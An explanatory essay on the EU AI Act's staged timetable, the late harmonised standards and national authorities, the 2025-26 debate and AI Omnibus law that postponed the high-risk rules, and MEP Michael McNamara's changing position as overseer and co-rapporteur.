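# Michael McNamara on delaying and simplifying the EU AI Act

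## The AI Act's timetable and McNamara's part in overseeing it

Michael McNamara is an Irish member of the European Parliament who has overseen, and later helped to amend, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages over several years. During 2025 some companies and governments asked the EU to "stop the clock" by postponing the dates on which rules already enacted would start to apply. In 2026 the EU did so for the rules on high-risk systems, and McNamara was one of the two members who negotiated that change for the Parliament.

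### Risk levels and original dates

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of each of the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits and then using the score to treat them worse without good reason.

High-risk systems are the next level down, and a company may sell them only if they meet strict requirements. There are two kinds, with different deadlines. An Annex III system, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, is high-risk because of its use. An Annex I system, such as the AI in a surgical robot, is high-risk because it is a product that EU product law already covers, or a safety component of one. Below the high-risk level, some systems carry only transparency duties (a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine), and most AI carries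 almost no duties.

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain this chapter. Parliament and the Council added it during the negotiations, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The duties fall on the company that provides the model, whatever its customers build with it. If a model reaches a defined level of capability, or if the Commission designates it, the provider must also evaluate the model and assess its risks to society at large. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) explains that the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models, through its AI Office, while national authorities oversee most AI systems.

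Article 113 of the Act fixed the dates. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* page preserves the original wording, which comes to this:

| Original date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models; rules on national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including the rules for Annex III systems |
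| 2 August 2027 | Rules for Annex I systems |

The first two stages began on time, although the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models was not due to start until August 2026. The EU later postponed the last two stages, so the Act now takes full effect in 2028.

### How a company proves compliance

Under the Act, a company that sells CV-sorting software must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Engineers cannot build directly to these legal requirements, which don't specify how accurate the system must be or which tests of the data will satisfy an inspector. Harmonised standards are meant to provide such details in technical terms.

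The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes how they are made. The Commission sends a formal request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts. Its experts come from industry, universities and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the drafts. A draft then goes out for public comment (the "enquiry") and normally to a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if it complies, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

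That last step gives the standard its legal force. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to prove it. The system still needs a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before the company sells it. The maker of CV-sorting software does this check itself. Some other systems need an independent assessor, called a notified body, but following standards can save a company that expense. Under Article 43 of the Act, a maker of remote biometric identification systems may assess its own product if it has applied the harmonised standards in full, but otherwise it needs a notified body.

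The standards are voluntary. A company can work out its own way of meeting the requirements and defend it if an authority asks, but it will be less certain that it complies and will probably spend more. In 2021 the Commission estimated the theoretical maximum cost of compliance at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. By November 2025, in a staff working document that the Council of the European Union circulated, the Commission expected costs to rise significantly if standards were missing, especially for smaller companies.

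There is little evidence for how much costs would rise. The Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and got 44 responses. A fifth of those who answered the question expected costs to be at least 80% higher without standards or similar tools, and about 27% expected them to be 20% to 50% higher. These are guesses by a small group of volunteers about rules that did not yet apply. The Commission also asked a panel of small and medium-sized firms what troubled them most about the Act. The most common answer was uncertainty over its scope and which rules applied (30%), followed by access to standards, guidance and other tools (18%). So the standards mattered, but having them would not have resolved all of the firms' complaints.

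### How late the standards and the authorities were

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law, and revised the request in June 2025 to match the final text. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of 31 August 2025.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. Even with these shortcuts, the target was the fourth quarter of 2026, at least about two months after the Annex III rules were due to apply, and the Commission's review would take further time. Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist who chairs the AIQI Consortium, attributed the delay partly to the size of the task. He also described heated disputes among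 the hundreds of experts over working methods and participation rules, in which speed conflicted with technical soundness and broad agreement.

The Official Journal published the first reference to a harmonised standard a year later. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026. The standard covers quality management, one of the ten areas in the Commission's request. On the original timetable, providers of Annex III systems would by then have been under the full rules for eleven weeks with no harmonised standard to rely on.

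National governments were late as well. Each member state had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. Market surveillance authorities check systems already on sale, and can demand documents and impose fines. Notifying authorities designate the notified bodies that assess systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that some states had still not formalised their choices a week before the deadline. In November the Commission wrote that "many" states had missed it, without giving a number.

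Progress was still slow in 2026. In March, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 states, Marcelin reports. Naming a contact point was only one of the things a state had to do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, also checked which authorities states had designated. It found on 17 June that nine states had designated both kinds of authority, twelve had partly done so, and six had named none.

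A missing authority causes different problems from a missing standard. Hanane Taidi, who heads the assessors' trade association, pointed out in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that a country's assessors cannot become notified bodies without a notifying authority. A company whose system needs outside assessment then has to wait or find a notified body in another member state. The missing authority is less of an obstacle for a company that assesses itself. In that case, the public bears more of the risk than the company does, since there may be nobody checking.

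### How the EU amends a law

The Commission could not suspend the dates on its own authority, however late the standards were, because the dates are part of the Act and changing them takes a new law. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal of 19 November 2025 usually known as the AI Omnibus, therefore had to go through the ordinary legislative procedure, as the Act itself had.

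Under that procedure, only the Commission can propose a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 governments, then each settle a position. In the Parliament, one or more committees prepare the text, and the full chamber has to back it before talks with the Council can start. The talks take place in trilogues, which are closed meetings of negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If the negotiators reach a deal, the Parliament and the Council must still each adopt the same text. Adoption in the Council requires the support of at least 55% of member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

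The Council agreed its mandate on the AI Omnibus on 13 March 2026. Five days later, the Parliament's two lead committees adopted their joint report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied.

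The process took about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Niestadt noted in March how much pressure the August deadline put on lawmakers. It also affected their bargaining. The postponement and the other amendments were in one text, so a negotiator who held out over another change risked the August deadline arriving before the standards were ready.

In this procedure, a rapporteur is the member who drafts the Parliament's position and leads its side in the trilogues. When two committees share a file, each names one, and the two are co-rapporteurs. Rapporteurs have real influence because they write the first draft, seek compromises with the members who follow the file for the other political groups, and judge during negotiations what the Council might accept. But they cannot introduce or withdraw a proposal, and they cannot bind the committees or the chamber,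 where each has a single vote. A co-rapporteur also needs the agreement of a colleague who may come from a rival group. The resulting 2026 law is a compromise between institutions, so no clause in it is by itself proof of what McNamara wanted.

### McNamara's offices

McNamara is a barrister. He represented Clare in the Irish parliament from 2011 to 2016 and from 2020 to 2024, and in 2020 he chaired its special committee on the response to Covid-19, according to IAPP's *Michael McNamara* page. In June 2024 he won a seat in the European Parliament for Ireland South. He is an independent and sits with the liberal Renew Europe group. He is a full member of the civil liberties committee and a substitute on the industry committee.

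McNamara did not negotiate the original Act. The Parliament and the Council reached a deal on it in December 2023, and the Parliament approved the text in March 2024, four months before he took his seat.

McNamara's part in overseeing the Act began that October, when Renew Europe chose him to co-chair the Parliament's working group on its implementation and enforcement. Kroet (2024) reported in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers* that he would represent the civil liberties committee and Benifei the internal market committee. McNamara was a newcomer, while Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, had been a co-rapporteur on the original law.

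The group cannot change the Act or overrule the Commission. It works by asking questions, mostly in private. It first met the AI Office on 24 October 2024. Bertuzzi (2024), in *European Parliament to remain 'alert' in AI Act's early days*, reported that its members asked who was helping to draft the code of practice and wanted to comment on the first draft. The code is a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties.

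At a later session, on 4 March 2026, the members took evidence from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who enforces the Act within the EU's own institutions. Wiewiórowski (2026) said in his address, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, that he had asked those institutions to look for banned practices and that they had reported none. His office had also mapped their potentially high-risk systems and found the most in employment and in security and justice. He had set up a separate unit for the work and was running a pilot to learn whether he had the staff and skills to offer EU bodies a regulatory sandbox, a testing ground usually provided for companies.

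By then McNamara had a second role, having become co-rapporteur on the AI Omnibus for the civil liberties committee in January 2026. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) named Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, as his counterpart for the internal market committee. He was now negotiating changes to a law whose application he was also supposed to oversee. Duball recalls in *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur* that he had already called a delay "acceptable" in 2025, provided that it was not a long one.

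## The cases for a pause and against any delay

By mid-2025, when McNamara called a delay "acceptable", companies, several EU governments and the United States had all asked for some kind of pause. They disagreed about which rules to pause, for how long, and what should happen to the Act in the meantime. Civil-society groups wanted the EU to keep the original dates.

### What companies asked for

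In early July 2025 the heads of more than 45 European companies and trade associations, among them ASML, Airbus and Mistral, sent the Commission a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business group led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, organised the letter and now lists 58 signatories. SAP and Spotify belong to the initiative but did not sign, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

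The request covered the high-risk rules due in August 2026 and the duties of general-purpose model providers, which were then a month away. The signatories complained that EU rules were unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. They argued that this held back both the companies developing AI and the ordinary industries that wanted to use it. A bank, an airline and a supermarket chain signed alongside AI start-ups. The standards were unfinished and the code of practice for general-purpose models was two months late, so companies had to pay for compliance work before they knew what the authorities would accept.

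The signatories also wanted the EU to use the two years to simplify the rules. That is a different reason for a pause from giving companies time to comply, and the two are in some tension. A company that is only waiting for standards can start work when they arrive, but one that expects simpler rules has a reason to put the work off. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), read the letter as a plea for legal certainty from people who accept that AI needs regulation. That is fair, but promising to rewrite the rules during the pause would also have created some uncertainty.

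The case for pausing the general-purpose rules soon weakened, because the code came out later that month. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Alphabet, Meta and Apple, had also pressed for slower implementation. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, blamed the drafters for the late code, telling Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, that they had lost months on ideas outside the Act's agreed scope, including one that legislators had rejected. CCIA also denied that big technology companies had dominated the drafting, because model providers made up only 5% of the roughly 1,000 participants. That share is weak evidence, because a few companies can have far more access than hundreds of small organisations.

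In February 2026, with the AI Omnibus already before the Parliament and the Council, DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for the digital industry, objected that the Commission had combined the delay with other amendments. It argued in *AI omnibus* (2026) that the August deadline would force lawmakers to rush those amendments along with the postponement, when EU laws had taken about 20 months on average in the previous parliamentary term. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a separate law, under an accelerated procedure, that would only move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028, so that lawmakers could take their time over the other amendments.

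The point about haste is good, and people who disliked the other amendments could have made it too, because two separate laws would have let a member vote for the delay and against the rest. But DIGITALEUROPE wanted the extra time for a much bigger reform. It proposed moving the AI requirements for all Annex I products into the laws for each type of product, and removing registration duties and what it saw as duplicate impact assessments.

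### Governments and Draghi

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's secretary of state for digital affairs, suggested pausing or postponing certain parts of the Act at a meeting of ministers on 6 June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation*. Poland held the Council's rotating presidency at the time. The EU had recently set a precedent by postponing some of its sustainability rules for companies.

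Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*, reported that Czechia proposed a two-year delay at the same meeting and that Germany was open to an extension. Spain warned that simplification must not become deregulation. The Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first EU leader to call for a pause, and described the rules as "confusing" without common standards. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA thought that a delay would be politically credible only if it required visible progress on the standards and the national authorities, and that critics would otherwise see it as a concession to industry. This was awkward for the governments, which were responsible for appointing those authorities.

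Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness has shaped much of the EU's economic agenda, joined the calls for a pause in September 2025. He said that the bans already in force had caused no major complications and that the code of practice had clarified responsibilities. But he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*.

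Draghi's pause would have covered fewer rules than the one the companies wanted, but he gave no end date and did not tie its end to the publication of the standards. The EU would also probably learn little about the drawbacks of rules that nobody yet had to follow. Trials and consultations could reveal some of them, but probably not enough to settle the matter.

### Pressure from the United States

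American officials attacked several EU digital laws in 2025, and much of their criticism was of laws other than the AI Act. At the Paris AI summit on 11 February, Vice-President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and called for international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), his examples of onerous EU law are the Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and the GDPR, which protects personal data.

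In written feedback in April, the US government asked the Commission to pause the AI Act's implementation, or at least to fix the draft code for general-purpose models, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU’s code of practice*. It wanted a more flexible code that kept closer to the Act, protected trade secrets better and clarified its relationship to copyright law. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that the letter also went to several European governments. Haeck noted that American technology companies had already made many of the same objections. He also found that the administration opposed the AI rules less publicly than it attacked the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition.

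This letter is the clearest evidence of American pressure for a pause. But the detailed demands were about the code, which covers general-purpose models rather than the high-risk systems whose rules the EU later postponed. The American complaint was still about the code in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, objected that leading American companies had to sign it to get access to the EU market (Bertuzzi (2025), in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*).

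In August Donald Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that did not remove laws targeting American technology companies. The words that Kroet and Genovese quote do not mention the AI Act. The Commission replied that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. Although the threat was not a request to delay the high-risk rules, it may well have made the Commission more cautious about the AI Act too, because a tariff would hurt the EU whichever law had provoked it.

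### The case against any delay

On 9 July 2025, 43 organisations and nine individual experts told the Commission that they opposed both delaying and reopening the Act. The *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, was signed by Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), among others. They accepted that the standards were late but mainly blamed industry, which they said had heavily influenced the drafting. On that view, a pause would reward the companies most responsible for the delay.

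The argument would be strong if the facts were clear, but Adam Leon Smith partly blamed the size of the task. A small firm waiting for a standard has also probably had no part in drafting it.

The signatories also doubted that the changes would stop at a delay. They argued that the EU's first "omnibus" of 2025 had greatly weakened its sustainability laws, the same area of law that provided the precedent for stopping the clock. They feared that even "targeted changes" to digital rules could go much further than promised. Politicians as well as campaigners were worried. Margrethe Vestager, the former competition commissioner, thought that reopening the Act so early would erode public trust, and the German MEP Axel Voss said that talk of rewriting it created uncertainty, as CEPA reported.

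The critics wanted the EU to finish its preparations instead of pausing. In EDRi's *The European Commission and Member States must keep AI Act national implementation* (23 September 2025), 31 organisations urged governments to name the overdue authorities. AlgorithmWatch makes a similar complaint about the 2026 law in *The AI Omnibus*, saying the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely work on standards before considering reopening the Act. Finishing the preparations is a better answer to the missing authorities than to the missing standards, because a government can appoint an authority whenever it chooses, but the Commission does not write the standards.

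In *The Digital Omnibus*, Eva Simon of Liberties pointed out that AI systems already help to decide who gets a job or welfare payments, and that border authorities and courts use them too. A delay leaves people exposed for longer to errors and discrimination by systems without adequate safeguards. Companies would save or postpone some costs, but a wrongly rejected job applicant would lose a protection the law had promised. Neither Simon nor the signatories of the company letter quantified the harm they feared, so it is difficult to weigh one against the other.

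Simon also thought that the Commission was giving in to large technology companies and the US government. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, cites research by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory described one consultation with 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. This is good evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show whether the Commission would have proposed a delay anyway because the standards were missing.

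### Systems already on the market

Some critics argued that a temporary delay would have permanent effects because of Article 111 of the Act. That article exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave Soares the example of hiring software. If a company puts such software on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not substantially alter it afterwards, the software may stay outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called this "a loophole" and expected it to encourage companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

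The legal text largely supports them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives the old and new wording, and both contain the exemption. The original cut-off for all high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new one is the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to qualify for the exemption with an Annex III system and two more years with an Annex I system.

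The preamble to the adopted AI Omnibus adds that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling others as long as the design stays the same. For example, a firm that sells its CV-sorting software to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same version to others in 2029. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted this rule in the Act's binding articles, but lawmakers left it in the preamble, which guides interpretation.

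Vranken went further and predicted that a large share of the systems launched before December 2027 would "never" have to comply. That is less certain, because high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. This deadline should cover many of the border, welfare and court systems that worried Simon. (Soares gives the date as 31 December 2030, which is the deadline for AI in certain large EU databases.) The Act's bans also apply to old systems.

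The lasting gap is therefore mainly in private uses such as hiring and credit. Its size will depend on how often companies redesign their software and on what authorities and courts count as a "significant" change. Many AI products change so often that they may lose the exemption within a few years, unless regulators treat most updates as minor.

### How the Commission's position changed

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, was open to a delay from the start. At the ministers' meeting on 6 June 2025 she said that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules applied, and that she did not "rule out" postponing parts of the Act, Bertuzzi reported. A few weeks later she told Politico that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. Pinsent Masons noted that the decision would depend partly on whether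 the standards were ready.

On 4 July the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, sounded much firmer. "There is no stop the clock," he told reporters in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also ruled out a grace period or a pause, explaining that the deadlines were law and the Commission had to enforce them. But the Commission could still propose to change them, and Regnier mentioned the simplification package planned for later in the year. When a journalist asked whether Virkkunen's decision was still coming, he did not deny it. Another spokesperson said that all options for the package remained open, according to IAPP.

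Regnier also offered some flexibility over when companies would have to start following the voluntary code of practice. Claims Journal's *EU* (2025) had reported the day before that the start would probably be at the end of the year. The legal duties that the code covers still began on 2 August.

By 22 September the Commission was wording its position more carefully. Yvo Volman, one of its directors, told the Parliament's civil liberties committee that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered, which left room for a partial one (Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025)). On 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and an official said that "simplification is not deregulation", as Cyprus Mail reported.

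The proposal was compatible with Volman's statement but hard to reconcile with Regnier's "no pause". By then it was clear the standards would be late, so the condition Virkkunen had set in June would not be met. Trump's threat and Draghi's speech came in the same months, and the dates alone don't show which of the three mattered most. But the Commission did not propose to pause the duties of general-purpose model providers, which both the European companies and the US government had asked for.

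## What McNamara opposed and what he accepted

McNamara's clearest statement in favour of a delay came in June 2025, when the code of practice was late. It was about the rules for general-purpose models, which the EU did not postpone. His acceptance of a delay to the high-risk rules is clear only from 2026. By then his reason was that the standards were missing, and he was also asking who had wanted the Act changed.

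### Statements in June and July 2025

Ten days after Virkkunen first declined to rule out a postponement, Politico quoted McNamara in an article that AzVision also ran as *EU's waffle on artificial intelligence law creates huge headache* (2025). He did not reject a postponement, but said that throwing everything out would risk "throwing out the baby with the bathwater". He wanted to know what Virkkunen intended to postpone and for how long, and the working group was to question her the next day, 17 June. In the same article, Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who had helped negotiate the Act, wanted the EU simply to enforce it.

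A week later, on 24 June, McNamara wrote an article for The Irish Times, *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI, but Europe must act*. He described Poland's call to stop the clock as a sign of unease among governments, some of which feared that the EU was moving too fast or might provoke trade disputes. But most of the article is about copyright, where one of his complaints was that the Act did too little. He thought it had failed to settle how to balance AI development against the interests of writers, musicians and news publishers, and he worried that a mood of "deregulation and simplification" would make this harder to fix.

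A day or two later, McNamara called a delay "acceptable" at a policy retreat in New Hampshire that IAPP (2024) had scheduled for 25 and 26 June 2025. Duball (2025) reported in *Navigate 2025* that he also said a long delay would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work". McNamara did not say how long was too long. He was talking mainly about the code of practice, which companies were counting on to show that they complied. It had been due on 2 May, and he thought that finishing it before the general-purpose rules began on 2 August "looks ambitious now".

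The drafters delivered the code on 10 July, which removed that reason for a delay. Six days later McNamara and Benifei welcomed it as a "compromise that retains core protections", as quoted in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They acknowledged that the drafters had faced pressure from lobbying and geopolitics. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025), they urged every provider to sign the code and follow it in full, and asked the Commission and governments to resist attempts to dilute it. The statement was joint, so its wording may owe as much to Benifei as to McNamara. Still, it fits McNamara's view in June that companies needed to know the rules first, which the code now allowed them to do.

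### The Renew Europe letter

There is little written record of McNamara's views between September and December 2025, when the Commission went from ruling out an overall moratorium to proposing a partial delay. For a co-chair's reports to committee on 24 September and 3 December, the European Parliament page on the working group has only video links, and it does not name the co-chair.

The main exception is Renew Europe's *Digital Package* (2025), a letter to Commission president Ursula von der Leyen that McNamara signed with four colleagues. It is dated 12 November, a week before the Commission published its proposals. The signatories objected mostly to changes in data protection law, but they also opposed a plan to drop a registration duty from the AI Act. Article 6(3) lets a company decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow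 procedural task, but the company must then register the system. The signatories warned that if this duty were dropped, companies could exempt themselves without "any public trace or scrutiny".

They also asked for proper consultation and an impact assessment, but did not mention the delay. Since they were listing the points they wanted the Commission to withdraw, they would probably have included any strong objection to the delay, though the omission doesn't prove that all five supported it.

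Renew Europe's response to the published proposals was mixed. In *Digital Omnibus*, Aziz-Rohlje (2025) said the group would support changes that made life easier for companies but wanted careful scrutiny of changes to the AI Act. Svenja Hahn, who had signed the letter, welcomed "much needed simplification". Fabienne Keller, who coordinates the group's work on McNamara's committee, put more weight on privacy and fundamental rights. Agence Europe's *'omnibus' simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework* described Renew as divided, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and The Left already planned to reject the proposals.

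McNamara's later statements are closer to Keller's than to Hahn's. In January he also raised the question of how far American technology lobbies had influenced the drafting, which the Renew letter did not. Stieffatre reported in *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan* that about thirty members from the three groups to Renew's left planned to ask the Commission the same question.

When he became co-rapporteur that month, he said the delay was meant to give governments and companies more time to prepare, and he did not object to it. His reservations were about the process. "Urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability," he said in a statement carried by Gript. He wanted the amendments to make the Act simpler to apply without weakening its core safeguards.

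### Legal certainty

In June 2025, McNamara accepted a delay because companies needed time and needed to know what they had to comply with. Companies also need to know when they must comply, and a proposal to postpone the rules can make that date less certain, even if it allows time for the standards to be ready. Tomasz Snażyk, head of the Polish business group AI Chamber, told Politico that the EU should either impose the rules or pause them, because people wanted to know for certain what was going on.

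Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, IAPP explains, the high-risk rules would start after the Commission confirmed that enough standards, guidelines or other support existed. Companies would then have six months to comply for Annex III systems and twelve for Annex I systems. Without that confirmation, the rules for Annex III systems would start anyway in December 2027. A firm selling CV-sorting software could not have known in advance which month to plan for. It also could not be sure that the proposal would become law before August 2026, and if it did not, the original start date would stand.

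Bertuzzi (2025), citing an internal document in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, reported that even supporters of a pause had concerns, and that governments found the criteria unclear and the timing hard to predict. Some asked what would happen if the standards were still missing when the delay ended.

Firms were freezing their compliance efforts, according to *'Pure Regulatory Chaos'*, the law firm Cooley's summary of a Politico article. Patrick Van Eecke, a Cooley partner, cautioned that work done now could be wasted if the rules changed. On 6 January 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) described slower investment in compliance and an unsettled AI-governance profession in *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*. Some governments were considering retroactive fixes in case the law came too late. But experts told him that companies might be better off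 preparing anyway, because early movers gain an advantage.

These reports do not show how many companies stopped work or how much work they stopped. Lawyers like Van Eecke mostly see their own clients and also sell compliance advice, but the reports are still plausible. Van Eecke warned about the content of the rules as much as the date, so a proposal that only moved the dates would have given companies less reason to stop.

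The freeze is the closest thing to evidence for McNamara's warning about lost momentum. It counts against a slow or vague delay, but it does not show that he was wrong to accept a delay at all, because keeping the August date would have left companies to comply without standards. In June he had asked Virkkunen what would be postponed and for how long. The proposal specified what would be postponed but not exactly for how long, and lawmakers later replaced the trigger with fixed dates.

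Buyers need certainty as well as sellers. Van Sparrentak argued that without enforcement, customers cannot tell which AI systems are safe or work well, and that this holds back adoption in Europe, where by one estimate only 13% of companies properly used AI. Her reasoning is sensible, but the figure is weak evidence for it because companies have many other reasons for not adopting AI.

### Whose pressure counted

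On 26 January 2026 the civil liberties committee questioned Commission officials about the digital and AI proposals. Andrews, in *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, reported that McNamara complained that many of the changes to the AI Act mirrored requests from large American technology companies. Ermert, in *Digital "Omnibus"*, reported that he called it astonishing that the drafts reproduced those companies' proposals article by article. He asked how far such demands, rather than practical problems with enforcement, explained some governments' requests for a delay.

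He then asked whether this set a precedent that EU regulation would stand only until powerful lobby groups, or powerful states outside the EU, questioned its benefit "to them, rather than to our citizens".

Legislatures are entitled to change their minds, and neither the Parliament nor the Council had to accept the Commission's draft. But both start from that draft, and if some companies have much better access while officials are writing it, a later vote doesn't fully correct the imbalance. McNamara also objected to the timing. The high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone, so there was no experience of them to justify the changes.

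Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general at the Commission, replied that the proposals followed months of consultation and that the Commission had listened to European businesses' concerns. She said Draghi's report on competitiveness was a driving force. She also said that standards were missing, and that the EU could either deal with the problem or ignore it and reach the deadline without legal certainty.

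Her point about the standards is correct and easy to check, but it justifies only some delay to the high-risk rules, not the other amendments. It is much harder to check whose concerns the Commission listened to. European and American companies had made many of the same requests, so a draft that matches an American company's proposal may match a European one just as closely.

Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish member, suggested a better test at the hearing. He wanted the Commission to produce a record of the reasoning that led it to revise laws not yet fully in force. Dated drafts and internal notes could show whether officials settled on a delay when the standards bodies reported problems, or after meetings with companies or American officials. It would also help to check which requests made by only one side reached the text.

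Some evidence points to pressure from inside the EU. In October 2025 Denmark, which then held the Council presidency, was pressing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued that companies could not comply without the right standards and guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*. France and Germany also backed a one-year postponement of certain obligations before the Commission proposed its own. The Commission's decision not to pause the general-purpose duties also suggests internal pressure, because those duties fall heavily on American companies.

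This makes it unlikely that American demands alone produced the delay, but the two kinds of pressure are hard to separate. McNamara had written in June that some governments feared trade disputes. A minister who asked for a pause because standards were missing may also have been worried about tariffs, and would have had little reason to say so in public.

By the summer McNamara put more weight on the practical explanation. In *Ireland's digital moment* (McNamara, 2026), published on 2 July, he wrote that the proposal was "at its crux driven by a stark, practical crisis", because standards would not be ready in time. In January he had asked whether problems of this kind really explained the calls for a delay. The evidence may have persuaded him over months of negotiation, but he had also just helped to negotiate the law and had an interest in presenting the delay as necessary. He still said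 in the same article that lobbying could shape such laws.

Others continued to worry about the precedent and used that argument against the deal McNamara had negotiated. In *AI Omnibus deal*, the digital rights network EDRi urged the Parliament to reject the deal, arguing that if this way of legislating became normal, the EU's digital rules would "remain permanently open to pressure" whenever safeguards became inconvenient.

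### Simplification without an impact assessment

McNamara's more general complaint was about omnibus laws, which amend many rules at once. In *Legislating in the age of AI*, an article from spring 2026, he admitted to an "instinctive unease" with them. He accepted that the EU should cut bureaucracy and remove contradictions between laws, but he thought "simplification" was often an attempt to erode protections, based on "business concerns" instead of impact assessments. In July he repeated that such laws are fast-tracked and that the AI Omnibus had come without an impact assessment, and he wrote that the result is sometimes "just weaker".

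McNamara was right that the proposal lacked an impact assessment. Francine Cunningham of the law firm Bird & Bird told Euronews (2025) on the day of the proposal that the omnibus process bypasses the usual impact assessments and consultations. An impact assessment normally compares several options, including leaving the law alone, and estimates who would gain and lose under each. An internal board then reviews its quality.

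The Commission did have some evidence, though. It published a staff working document that includes the surveys of companies about late standards and compliance costs. It also held a public consultation on the simplification package from mid-September to mid-October 2025, so Cunningham's remark about consultations is a little too sweeping. It estimated that the whole digital package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to Capacity's *The impact of delaying the EU AI Act* (2025).

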